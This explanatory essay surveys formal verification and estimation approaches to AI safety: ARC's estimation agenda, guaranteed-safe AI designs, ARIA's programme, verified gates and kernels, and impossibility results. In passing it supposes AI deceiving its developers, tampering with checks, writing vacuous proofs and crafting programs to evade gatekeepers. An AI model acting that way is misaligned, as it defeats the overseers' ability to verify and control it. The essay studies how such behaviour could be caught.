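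ARC is betting that there is always a reason. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might have an average output of 0.49 when a simple heuristic argument predicts 0.5. That difference is too big to be chance, and about 10,000 samples would reveal it. Perhaps different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which π can specify. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the output happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then π only needs to identify those bits, and G can check the combinations directly.

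No one has proved the conjecture that every such surprise has a short explanation. It would also imply that we can estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

### What works on random networks

ARC's main demonstration so far is on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights over normally distributed inputs. MLPs are simple networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer.

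Their method extends the calculation with x₁ and x₂. It describes the activity in each layer by its cumulants, which are the means, the variances and covariances, and higher-order statistics that measure departures from a bell curve. A ReLU causes such a departure. If z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, ReLU(z) has a mean of about 0.4 and is exactly 0 half the time, which no bell curve can match. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to a chosen order K. For wide random networks, the squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of units per layer.

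In theory, this needs about n times less computation than sampling for the same accuracy, if the network is wide enough and its depth stays fixed. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, so the team tested ReLU networks experimentally. At 256 units per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they started to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC's code often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised it.

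The results for rare events are more interesting for safety. With about as much computation as running 5,695 samples takes, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%. The team also used the estimates to train a tiny network to copy another, with 8 and 16 units per layer. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

A network with four hidden layers of this width has about 330,000 weights, more than the vision transformers that verifiers could not handle in the 2026 competition. But the comparison favours the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) method, because random weights are close to independent, as the method assumes. Training creates relationships between weights, which can make particular high-order cumulants important. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction.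 The inductive step, which would update the estimate after each step of training, is still missing.

Even in the base case, current methods "break down as the depth grows", according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. ARC opened this contest for better algorithms in June 2026, with at least $100,000 in prizes, and strongly expects the best solutions to avoid sampling entirely. However, one entrant's own report, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), describes a mixture of three parts propagation and one part sampling that did better than either alone. That is a single result on a public test set. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives 17 October 2026 as the closing date.

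Results on trained language models are less encouraging. ARC's first empirical paper, from 2024, estimated the probability that a small transformer would output a particular rare word. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC reported that methods using the model's internals beat naive sampling. But in *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi calls the paper a negative result for ARC's agenda because the method based on ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. He adds that these were only first experiments.

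### From an estimate to a safer model

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes how the parts of ARC's research should eventually fit together. Developers would monitor a model's training, detect structure as it appears in the weights, and turn it into advice for an estimator. The estimator would use this advice and a description of the model's likely inputs to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. If building this explanation of the model takes as long as training it, the computation required roughly doubles, an alignment tax of 100% that ARC considers small.

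Most of these steps are still conjecture. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Years ago, ARC named the search for explanations as its main technical risk in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*. Matolcsi, who spent a little over a year at ARC and left sceptical, argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that an explanation can cover only some of a model's many behaviours, so ARC needs a way to choose which are worth explaining. He thinks ARC cannot explain anything interesting without solving this problem, and that nobody knows how to solve it.

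ARC has also spent little time on realistic inputs. Winer would learn what people ask a model from ordinary samples, because training may have shaped the model to fool its developers, but natural inputs have not been shaped to do so. That seems reasonable for homework questions, but an intruder writing messages to the company's server AI is trying to fool it. Even if an estimate based on last month's messages is accurate for them, it could be useless for the intruder's.

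Someone also has to define "catastrophe". ARC has an advantage over the verifiers of the last section, because its definition can be any program, not just a formula. For example, it can be a group of language models that investigate an output. But a model cleverer than those investigators could fool them, and a low estimate would then show only that the model rarely gets caught.

### Harm that lies between the parts

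All of this depends on breaking a network into pieces simple enough to analyse. Winer warns that checking a model one neuron at a time would reveal no deception, however deceptive the whole model was, because no single neuron can be deceptive. Deception, like any other thinking, "lives in how the components interact". The same worry applies to splitting a task, since each subtask can look innocent while the whole does harm.

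Assuming that conditions are independent can cause a large error, as the example with three conditions shows. Suppose the server AI wipes the database only when a message contains a certain code, the backup is offline and the administrator has logged out. Each condition holds for one in a million inputs. If they are independent, the probability of a wipe is one in 10^18, which is negligible. But if an intruder who sends the code also takes the backup offline and logs the administrator out, the three conditions always occur together. The true probability is then one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate, even though the probability of each condition was measured correctly.

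Winer answers that the pieces must be harmless on their own and also unable to "conspire", which is why ARC looks for terms that are uncorrelated as far as anyone can tell. Independence must therefore be checked, not just assumed. For a trained model, that check requires the same ability to find structure that is still missing. It may be impossible on the finished weights, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore wants to record structure during training, before anything could hide it.

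ARC also has an idea for catching what an estimate misses, called mechanistic anomaly detection. It would flag an output that looks good but was produced in an unusual way, such as a report that the database is intact when the AI has tampered with the check. Winer says nobody has managed to turn this into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he cannot begin to explain how it would work.

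## Guarantees from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier

The proofs and estimates so far concern a network's outputs. But whether deleting a folder does harm depends on what else is on the servers, which no analysis of the network's weights will reveal.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a design that covers outcomes as well as outputs. A "guaranteed safe" AI comes with a quantitative guarantee, which three components produce together:

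- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions change its surroundings. Given a proposed action, it predicts what might follow.
- The safety specification defines which of those outcomes are acceptable, or how probable an unacceptable one may be.
- The verifier takes the world model, the specification and the AI (or a single action it proposes), and tries to produce a certificate that the specification holds.

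In the simplest arrangement, a gatekeeper blocks any action that lacks a certificate. Because the certificate covers what the AI does, the guarantee does not depend on how developers built the AI or whether anyone understands it.

### From a proposed action to a certificate

Suppose the server AI also runs the cooling and proposes switching it off for ten minutes to save power. The specification requires the room to stay below 30 °C. According to the world model, the room is at 22 °C and warms by 0.2 to 0.5 degrees a minute without cooling. In the worst case the room reaches 22 + 10 × 0.5 = 27 °C, so the verifier can issue a certificate without knowing the exact rate.

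If the engineers know only that the rate is between 0 and 1 degree a minute, the worst case is 32 °C and the verifier has to reject the action, even if the true rate is 0.3 and the room would have stopped at 25 °C. A model that allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps more, is a sound over-approximation. It never leads the verifier to approve an unsafe action, but it can rule out safe ones, and it rules out more of them when the engineers know less.

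The range of warming rates is an example of Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can say how probable each possibility is. Other uncertainties do come with probabilities, such as a fan that fails once in 10,000 hours. One way to write a guarantee that covers both is

P(specification violated, according to m) ≤ δ for every model m in the set M,

where M contains all the models that the engineers could not rule out and δ is the accepted risk. Dalrymple and colleagues think that society should ideally choose such limits by collective deliberation.

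They suggest treating people in the same way. An accurate and readable model of human behaviour would amount to a general AI, so the world model can instead give a set of things a person might do, and the verifier checks them all. This works for "an administrator may log in at any time", but it works badly for a chatbot because people might do almost anything after reading a message. A set wide enough to be sound would include a harmful reaction to nearly every message, so the verifier would block nearly everything the chatbot could say.

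Ten minutes of cooling is easy to check, but a controller may run for years. Suppose it halves the gap x between the room's temperature and the target every minute. Let V(x) = x². A minute later, V is (x/2)² = x²/4, so V never grows, and a room that starts within 2 degrees of the target stays within 2 degrees. Proving this inequality covers any length of time without a simulation. V is called a Lyapunov function. Nobody can write one by hand for a very complicated system, but engineers can train a neural network to supply one and then verify the inequality. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, favours such certificates because checking them takes far less work than finding them.

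Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees than a proof that the AI always meets the specification. The verifier may prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation. If it cannot, it may estimate such a limit with a method that converges on the right answer as computing power grows. The estimate is the easiest to obtain, but developers have to stop computing at some point, and they cannot know from convergence alone how far off the estimate still is.

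### Levels of world model and specification

The paper ranks world models and specifications by how much safety each would give if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are hidden in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of human judges |
| 2 | An AI that generates causal models, tested against models made by people | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI |
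| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are easy to formalise |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Logical rules whose terms rely on neural networks |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | Rules that AI puts together from parts audited by people |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties |
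| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context |

Engineers can use different levels for different parts of one system, such as a strict model of its sensors and a looser model of its users. The gate in front of the company's servers is close to Level 5 for world models because it blocks unlisted commands whatever is happening on the servers.

Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft and cars. For messier environments, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which experts can read and which calculates how likely each outcome is. Another option is to infer many competing theories from data and weight each by how well it fits. Doing this exactly would take too much computing power, so developers would have to approximate.

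Unlike a training reward, a specification must be something the AI can satisfy completely. The robot vacuum cleaner that dumped its dirt to collect it again could always score higher by repeating this. If it only had to keep the dust below a set level, it could meet the target and stop.

Broad concepts are still hard to specify. For example, whether a chatbot's advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The rule "never give advice that the AI believes to be harmful" doesn't depend on those facts, but checking it requires reading the AI's beliefs from its network. At Level 4, a rule such as "the robot never touches a person" is stated in precise logic, but it relies on an image classifier to decide what counts as a person, and nobody can prove that the classifier is correct.

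### The claim that only proof will do

Tegmark and Omohundro, who helped write the paper, had already gone further in *Provably safe systems* (2023), which argued that provable safety is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). They want secure hardware to check a proof before any dangerous action. For example, a chip would run a program only if the program carried a proof of its own safety.

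The proposal relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. One proof checker for a large mathematical library has only 300 lines of code, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both the program and its proof, as long as it did not write the checker. However intelligent the AI is, it cannot prove something false. Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so they expect most deployed programs to be ordinary code, which AI would write by extracting what a network had learned.

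Their case for "only" starts from Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, any statement that is true in every situation a set of axioms allows has a proof from those axioms. Even the largest computer has a finite number of states. They therefore argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find and a malicious one will exploit.

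This argument is right in principle for a fully described computer, but the proof may be far too long to find. A device with only 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, and a failed search for a proof does not show that any of them is dangerous. The argument is weaker still outside the computer. If nobody can prove from a set of axioms that a virus is harmless, those axioms allow a world in which it does harm, but that may not be the real world. Any axioms about human biology that people could write today would leave out so much that they would allow the virus to be either harmful or harmless.

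Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a society could be safe without checking any proofs, but they argue that nobody could be sure it was safe, because an adversary can fake evidence and manipulate beliefs. This is a good reason to use proofs where they are available, but it does not make proofs about the outside world easier to obtain.

### What a DNA synthesiser would have to prove

Tegmark and Omohundro discuss an attack in which terrorists use an AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make its DNA and spread the virus with drones. Tegmark and Omohundro want proof requirements to block the attack at every stage, including at the DNA synthesiser, a machine that builds DNA from a given sequence.

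A narrow version of the requirement is that the machine never makes a sequence on a fixed list L:

for every order s that the machine builds, no sequence in L appears in s.

Both s and the entries in L are strings of letters, so programmers can define "appears in" exactly and prove that the screening program applies it to every order. The proof needs no biology, but experts do need it to compile the list. If they leave out a dangerous virus, the theorem remains true and the machine will make the virus.

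The hardware is harder to verify. The proof is useless if someone can bypass the screening program, so engineers also have to show that the machine builds only what the program approves, even when an attacker has the machine in a laboratory. Omohundro says that this requires a model of the adversary. A proof about the software is enough if attackers can only send data, but if they can open the case, engineers need a model of the physical device and proofs that go beyond today's practice.

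*Provably safe systems* lists this among its unsolved problems. The device might have sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic fields, and erase its cryptographic keys when they detect tampering. Ideally, its designers would prove that it detects every physically possible attack. Even then, an attacker could set off the alarm to disable the machine.

The broad version of the requirement is that nothing the machine makes can harm anyone.

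| What the proof needs | Machine never makes a listed sequence | Nothing it makes can harm anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A list and a rule for matching | A definition of harm |
| Biology | None, once experts have compiled the list | What every possible sequence does in any human body, and in anything else it could infect or alter |
| Software | A screening program that checks every order | A program that checks a separate safety proof for every order |
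| Hardware | Resistance to every attack in the adversary model | The same |
| Later use | None | How people might combine, change or spread the product |

Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Researchers have to measure these facts, which differ between people.

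A safe compromise is to let the machine make only sequences that experts have already approved. Proving that it obeys this rule is about as easy as proving that it obeys the list of banned sequences. But researchers often order DNA because nobody has made it before, and the machine would not make it for them.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson criticises these proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that formal verification works on fully specified systems of symbols and rules, but physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules. Dalrymple and colleagues disagree about physics. They think the best current theories are completely accurate in some domains, and that quantum gravity, for example, makes no difference to today's AI systems.

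*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's related worry that a safety proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. The design can address this with a specification that requires the system to stay within conditions where experiments have confirmed the theory.

Computing power is a bigger obstacle than unknown physics. Dalrymple and colleagues expect "immense computational complexity" in deriving world models from physical laws. They hope to build the models in layers, as scientists do when they describe a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. But scientists usually choose each layer's simplifications by measuring the thing they want to describe, so many of the steps from basic physics to a living cell remain unproved.

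Omohundro answers that engineers design systems so that people can be confident in their safety, and so do not have to verify the world as they find it. Every branch of engineering has simplified models for this purpose. Chip designers, for instance, follow rules that strongly guarantee how a chip will behave. This is convincing for chips, firewalls and cooling systems. But nobody designed the human body to be easy to verify, so Dickson's objection still applies to the broad claim about DNA.

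Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect good enough data about the starting conditions, even if they knew all the rules. He imagines that proving a DNA sequence safe would require simulating whole human bodies, with some 36 trillion cells each, for years. Defenders of the design reply that the statements about the world used in a guarantee must be true but can be vague. In the cooling example, a range of warming rates was enough.

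They would also compare the model's predictions with what happens after deployment. Ammann describes combining a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller. In the server room, the AI could be the main controller, and the backup could be a simple program that turns the cooling to full power. The verifier then has to prove only that the backup could still keep the room below 30 °C after the AI's next action. If it cannot prove this, the backup takes over. Without the backup, the verifier would have to prove that the AI will keep the room safe for years.

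A system with a guarantee still needs a monitor, because the guarantee depends on the world model and a monitor can detect when that model is wrong. Monitoring answers Dickson's objection if the system has a safe state to return to and problems develop slowly enough to notice. It is not enough when the harm can't be undone, as with leaked customer data or a released virus.

The remaining objection is that the proof covers the model and not reality, which is also Hatfield-Dodds's main complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that engineers can include the model's own unreliability in the calculation. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the AI safe in the model for n steps. Then the AI is safe in the real world with probability at least

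(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee for the server AI is 99% after 100 commands, but only 37% after 10,000. The true probability may be much higher, but nobody has shown that it is. The engineers would need an ε of about one in a million to get back to 99% for 10,000 commands. They have to estimate ε from experience with the model because no proof can supply it, and their estimate may not hold in new situations or when somebody is trying to make the model fail.

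The paper adds that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, which is an advantage if people can check them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using good models with wide safety margins. It gives less support to formal proof, because the models improved through engineers comparing them with real bridges.

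A further reply is that an AI can seriously threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require accurate models of the world. If the danger is real, accurate enough models must be possible. But an attacker and a defender need to know different things. A terrorist needs only one virus that works, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover every sequence that anyone might order, so an AI could know enough to carry out an attack long before anyone knew enough to prove the guarantee.

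### Did the critics attack the wrong proposal?

Defenders complain that Dickson took the hardest problem he could find, proving arbitrary DNA safe, and ignored the narrower checks they had in mind. A comment under his essay quotes one such check, "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", and attributes it to Dalrymple and colleagues. Omohundro denies that he and Tegmark proposed the kind of automatic system Dickson criticises.

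The complaint is fair as applied to the narrow wording, but the critics did not invent the broad version. *Provably safe systems* says that an AI for biochemical design would make only things that were "provably safe for humans", and that DNA synthesis machines would not run without a proof of safety.

A machine that refuses listed sequences would usefully stop an attacker from ordering a known virus, but it would not stop an AI from designing a new one, and new designs are a large part of why people worry about AI and biology. Tegmark and Omohundro can defend the narrow claim as something engineers might achieve, but it gives little support to their claim that proofs would keep people safe from a superintelligent adversary.

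Manipulation raises the same difficulty. Defenders of the design want it to handle AI systems so persuasive that people should not talk to them directly. One idea is to accept only answers that are provably correct and unique. If a problem has one valid solution, the AI can only give that solution or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information and has no room for a hidden message. This could work for a scheduling problem with a rule for breaking ties, but a request for advice or for an essay has no unique answer.

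### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, an attempt to build such systems. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. It runs from mid-2024 to late 2027.

Under the original plan, mathematicians and programmers would build tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. A machine learning team would train AI to use the tools, and other teams would apply the results to physical systems. In 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gave the aim as developing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". According to Ammann, ARIA hoped that useful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper.

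The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams were working on applications in April 2025, two of them led from Oxford. A separate call offered £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the software platform. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice for that call, there would be a decision after 12 months on whether each project should continue.

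ARIA cancelled the machine learning part in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities he had planned to fund, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

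ARIA then dropped a planned second phase on physical systems, though existing projects could finish, and turned to cybersecurity applications. It had hoped to show that AI behind a gatekeeper was a much less risky product than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan relied on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, a hypothesis ARIA now calls false on its *Safeguarded AI* page.

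Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Her plan says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely", so the programme will try to make society more resilient by helping large numbers of AI agents write software and other designs that come with proofs. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. It is still accepting applications, but expects to fund only a few more.

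As of December 2026, ARIA's programme page listed no finished system with the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues describe. The one application it covers in detail is medicine supply chains. The team working on this interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test them. For the theory, ARIA wanted a dissertation-length definition of its modelling languages. Its *Funded projects* list from September 2026 marks several theory projects as closed and others as active.

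The changes do not show that the design fails. ARIA cancelled the machine learning work because AI was improving faster than it had expected, and later progress supports the bet on tools. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. But ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems, which would have been a better test of whether world models can be accurate enough. Cybersecurity avoids much, but not all, of the messy world that Dickson wrote about. In *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs* (2026), Saxe points out that specifications never capture everything people want, and that modern programs depend on other organisations' systems, which nobody can fully observe.

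Ammann's plan also leaves open how far the work depends on AI having good goals. An AI that writes a proof does not need to be trustworthy, because the checker will reject a bad proof. But the checker cannot check whether the specification and the world model are right, and under the programme AI would help write those too. Ammann therefore expects people to concentrate on auditing them. She lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

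## Verifying the software around an AI, and the theorems that limit it

Engineers can also use proofs to verify just the ordinary software through which an AI model reaches files, networks and machines, such as the gate in front of the company's servers, and leave the model itself unproved. This is much less ambitious than guaranteeing what happens in the world.

Security specialists give this work some priority. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts which work on AI security matters most. Frameworks for controlling what AI agents may do ranked third. Provable mechanisms that prevent specific dangerous actions, such as copying data out without authorisation, ranked ninth. The paper discloses that one co-author co-founded a company that could profit from both.

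### One rule about one folder

Suppose the company's AI may do anything except change the customer database, which sits in the folder /customers. The gate receives each request as an operation and a file path. It works out which file the path really leads to, and refuses if the operation would change anything in /customers. The theorem to prove is:

for every sequence of requests r₁, …, rₙ, the contents of /customers after rₙ are the same as before r₁.

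The proof takes one request at a time. Suppose the folder is unchanged after k requests. If request k + 1 would change /customers, the gate refuses it. Otherwise, the request leaves the folder as it was. Either way, the folder is unchanged after k + 1 requests, and therefore after any number.

This argument holds for any AI because the theorem covers every possible request, whether it comes from a helpful model, a hostile one or a random number generator.

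Trying to write the proof can also expose bugs. A careless programmer might block only paths that start with "/customers". That check would miss /tmp/../customers/orders, which leads into the database because ".." means "go up one folder". Testers may never try a path like this, but the proof will fail until the programmer deals with it.

Even with this theorem, the AI can do harm through actions that the rule permits. For example, it could email the customers' records to a stranger or shut down the web shop without changing any files in /customers.

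The proof also assumes that every request goes through the gate, which the operating system has to ensure, and that the hardware does what its manual specifies. A hardware fault that flips one bit in memory could turn "refuse" into "allow".

Finally, people have to configure the system correctly, because a proof about one part does not cover how they connect it to the rest. If an administrator moves the database to /clients and forgets to update the rule, the gate will protect an empty folder. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that agents in misconfigured tests had reached outside systems.

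### What it cost to verify seL4

The gate relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what every other program can use. The best-known verified kernel is seL4. According to *PROMISE* (2026), it was the first complete general-purpose kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification.

The proof works by refinement. An abstract specification describes what each kernel operation should do, a more detailed specification describes how, and the C code implements it. The proof shows that neither the detailed specification nor the code does anything that the level above it rules out. Among other things, this means that the kernel cannot crash.

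Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly. Its proof has roughly 200,000 lines, and the original verification took about 20 person-years. This works out to about 23 lines of proof for each line of C, and about 435 lines of verified C per person-year. At that rate, verifying a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years, and everyday operating systems have many millions.

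Even after a kernel is verified, changing it can break old proofs and require new ones, so engineers keep the verified part as small as they can. seL4 is a microkernel, which leaves jobs such as managing files to separate programs and controls what each one can access. To prove the rule about /customers for a system running on seL4, the company would also have to verify the program that manages the files.

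### Proofs written by AI

How much of the 20 person-years AI can save depends first of all on how many of its proofs pass the checker.

Zhang and colleagues trained a fairly small language model, AutoReal-Prover, on about 200,000 explained steps from existing seL4 proofs. It proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems that they had kept out of the training data. The best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different selection of 340 theorems, so the comparison is rough.

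AutoReal-Prover also received the definitions and lemmas (smaller theorems) relevant to each proof. Working out which lemmas to prove is a large part of the human work, so a model that proves half the theorems would not halve the 20 person-years. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a seL4 theorem that two general reasoning models failed to prove. Both identified the kind of proof but misused a proof command that seL4's proofs depend on.

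Newer models have done much better, as Anthropic's proofs about 123 open-source libraries suggest, but most of the evidence comes from mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Quartz (2026) reports that every step was proved. According to OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model translated the arguments into Lean itself.

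In September, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI says the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). If that ratio is typical, formalising and verifying a solution adds only about a fifth to the time taken to find it.

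On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

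OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more. Lean would have rejected this error in a formal version of the argument. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, and is mainly worried about the proofs that have no Lean version.

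These results do not carry over directly to software. Zhang and colleagues point out that proofs about real systems usually have more steps than the standard mathematical test problems and rely on far more background. They also have to stay valid as programmers change the code. But most of these proofs are tedious and need no new ideas, which should suit AI, and a model that repairs broken proofs would reduce the work of maintenance too. A verified gate will probably come to require far less work than seL4 did.

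### Someone still has to read the theorem

Once proofs are cheap, the specification becomes the bottleneck, because people still have to decide whether the proved statement is the one they wanted.

This has already caused confusion over the Navier–Stokes proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the mismatch does not invalidate the result, but the Lean code does not verify the paper's argument.

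Mathematicians had known the statement of the Navier–Stokes problem for decades, but nobody has studied one company's access rules that closely. Suppose the company asks an AI for a gate and a proof that "if the configuration file is valid, no request changes /customers". If the AI defines "valid" so strictly that no file qualifies, the statement is true whatever the gate does, so the checker will accept the proof even if the gate lets every request through. This can happen through an honest mistake as well as through deception.

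A gate that refuses every request also satisfies the rule about /customers, so the specification must also state what the gate has to let through, for example that every request to restart a listed machine succeeds. Reviewers have to read all these statements and every definition they depend on. That is much less work than reading 200,000 lines of proof, but people can't hand it over entirely to an AI unless they already trust that AI.

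### Rice's theorem

Some researchers argue that verification has a limit that would remain even if proofs were easy to produce and specifications were written carefully. They usually start from Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Take the property "never deletes customer data". The argument goes as follows:

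1. Suppose a checker C always gives the right answer about this property.
2. Take any program M and write a new program Q, which runs M in isolation and then deletes the customer data.
3. Q deletes the data only if M finishes, so C's answer about Q reveals whether M ever finishes.
4. No algorithm can always work that out. If one could, someone could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code and does the opposite, stopping if the answer is "runs forever" and running forever if the answer is "stops".

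So C cannot exist, which is a stricter limit than NP-completeness. The theorem concerns only what programs do, so an algorithm can still easily decide whether a program's text has fewer than 100 lines.

The gate for /customers avoids the problem because it checks each request as it arrives, without predicting what a program will do later. Rice's theorem matters if the gatekeeper has to approve a whole program, such as a maintenance script the AI has written, before it runs.

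### What the recent impossibility papers prove

Several preprints from 2025 and 2026 apply results like this to AI safety. Some of them claim more than they prove.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that must support each verdict with machine-checkable evidence. If the rule forbids an action, the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until it takes that action. But no method can certify every safe program, because a program that has behaved well for a thousand steps may still break the rule on the next. For the rules "never reveal a secret" and "always answer eventually", no method can certify every safe program or confirm every violation.

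One of the paper's examples is a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that no such number exists. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so anyone who certified it as safe would have proved the conjecture.

Another program searches for evidence of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and misbehaves if it finds any. A sound gatekeeper can never accept such evidence, so the program never misbehaves, but the gatekeeper can't certify it as safe. Whatever sound rules the gatekeeper uses, someone can write such a program that is only slightly longer than the rules.

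The theorems assume that programs may run for any length of time and use any amount of memory. To check only what a program does in its first hour, the gatekeeper can run it in a sandbox for an hour. No method that is always right can be much faster than this on every program.

Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs. About 1.6% performed the forbidden action, and running each program for 128 steps caught all of them. So the difficult cases are rare among random programs, but an AI trying to get past a gatekeeper could write them on purpose. A gatekeeper that relies on short tests would let harmful programs through, while a sound one would reject them.

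Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, models an AI's self-modification as a rule that turns each version of its program into the next. Gumbau Mezquita claims that even if people know the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be.

The theorem behind this claim is weaker. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the change will alter the program's status (safe or unsafe). The difficulty may lie entirely in determining whether the current version is safe. In the paper's example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and after the change it answers at most one. The change makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can predict the result.

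As stated, the theorem also covers only properties that a program which does nothing would lack, so it covers "always answers" but not "never deletes data". The claim can be repaired for prohibitions. Suppose the rule makes the next version delete data if the current version ever finishes running. Then even someone who knows that the current version is safe would have to solve the halting problem to predict whether the next one is.

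But developers don't have to allow such a rule. They can require a proof for each new version and keep the old version if nobody finds one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can in principle settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though it may take far too long. The paper also argues that any AI able to check a general AI must itself be general, and so just as hard to verify. This argument doesn't apply to proof checkers, which can be very simple programs even when the system they certify is complicated.

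Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses a different approach. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which measures how complicated a string x is by counting the characters in the shortest program that can print x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a string of a million random characters almost always has high complexity.

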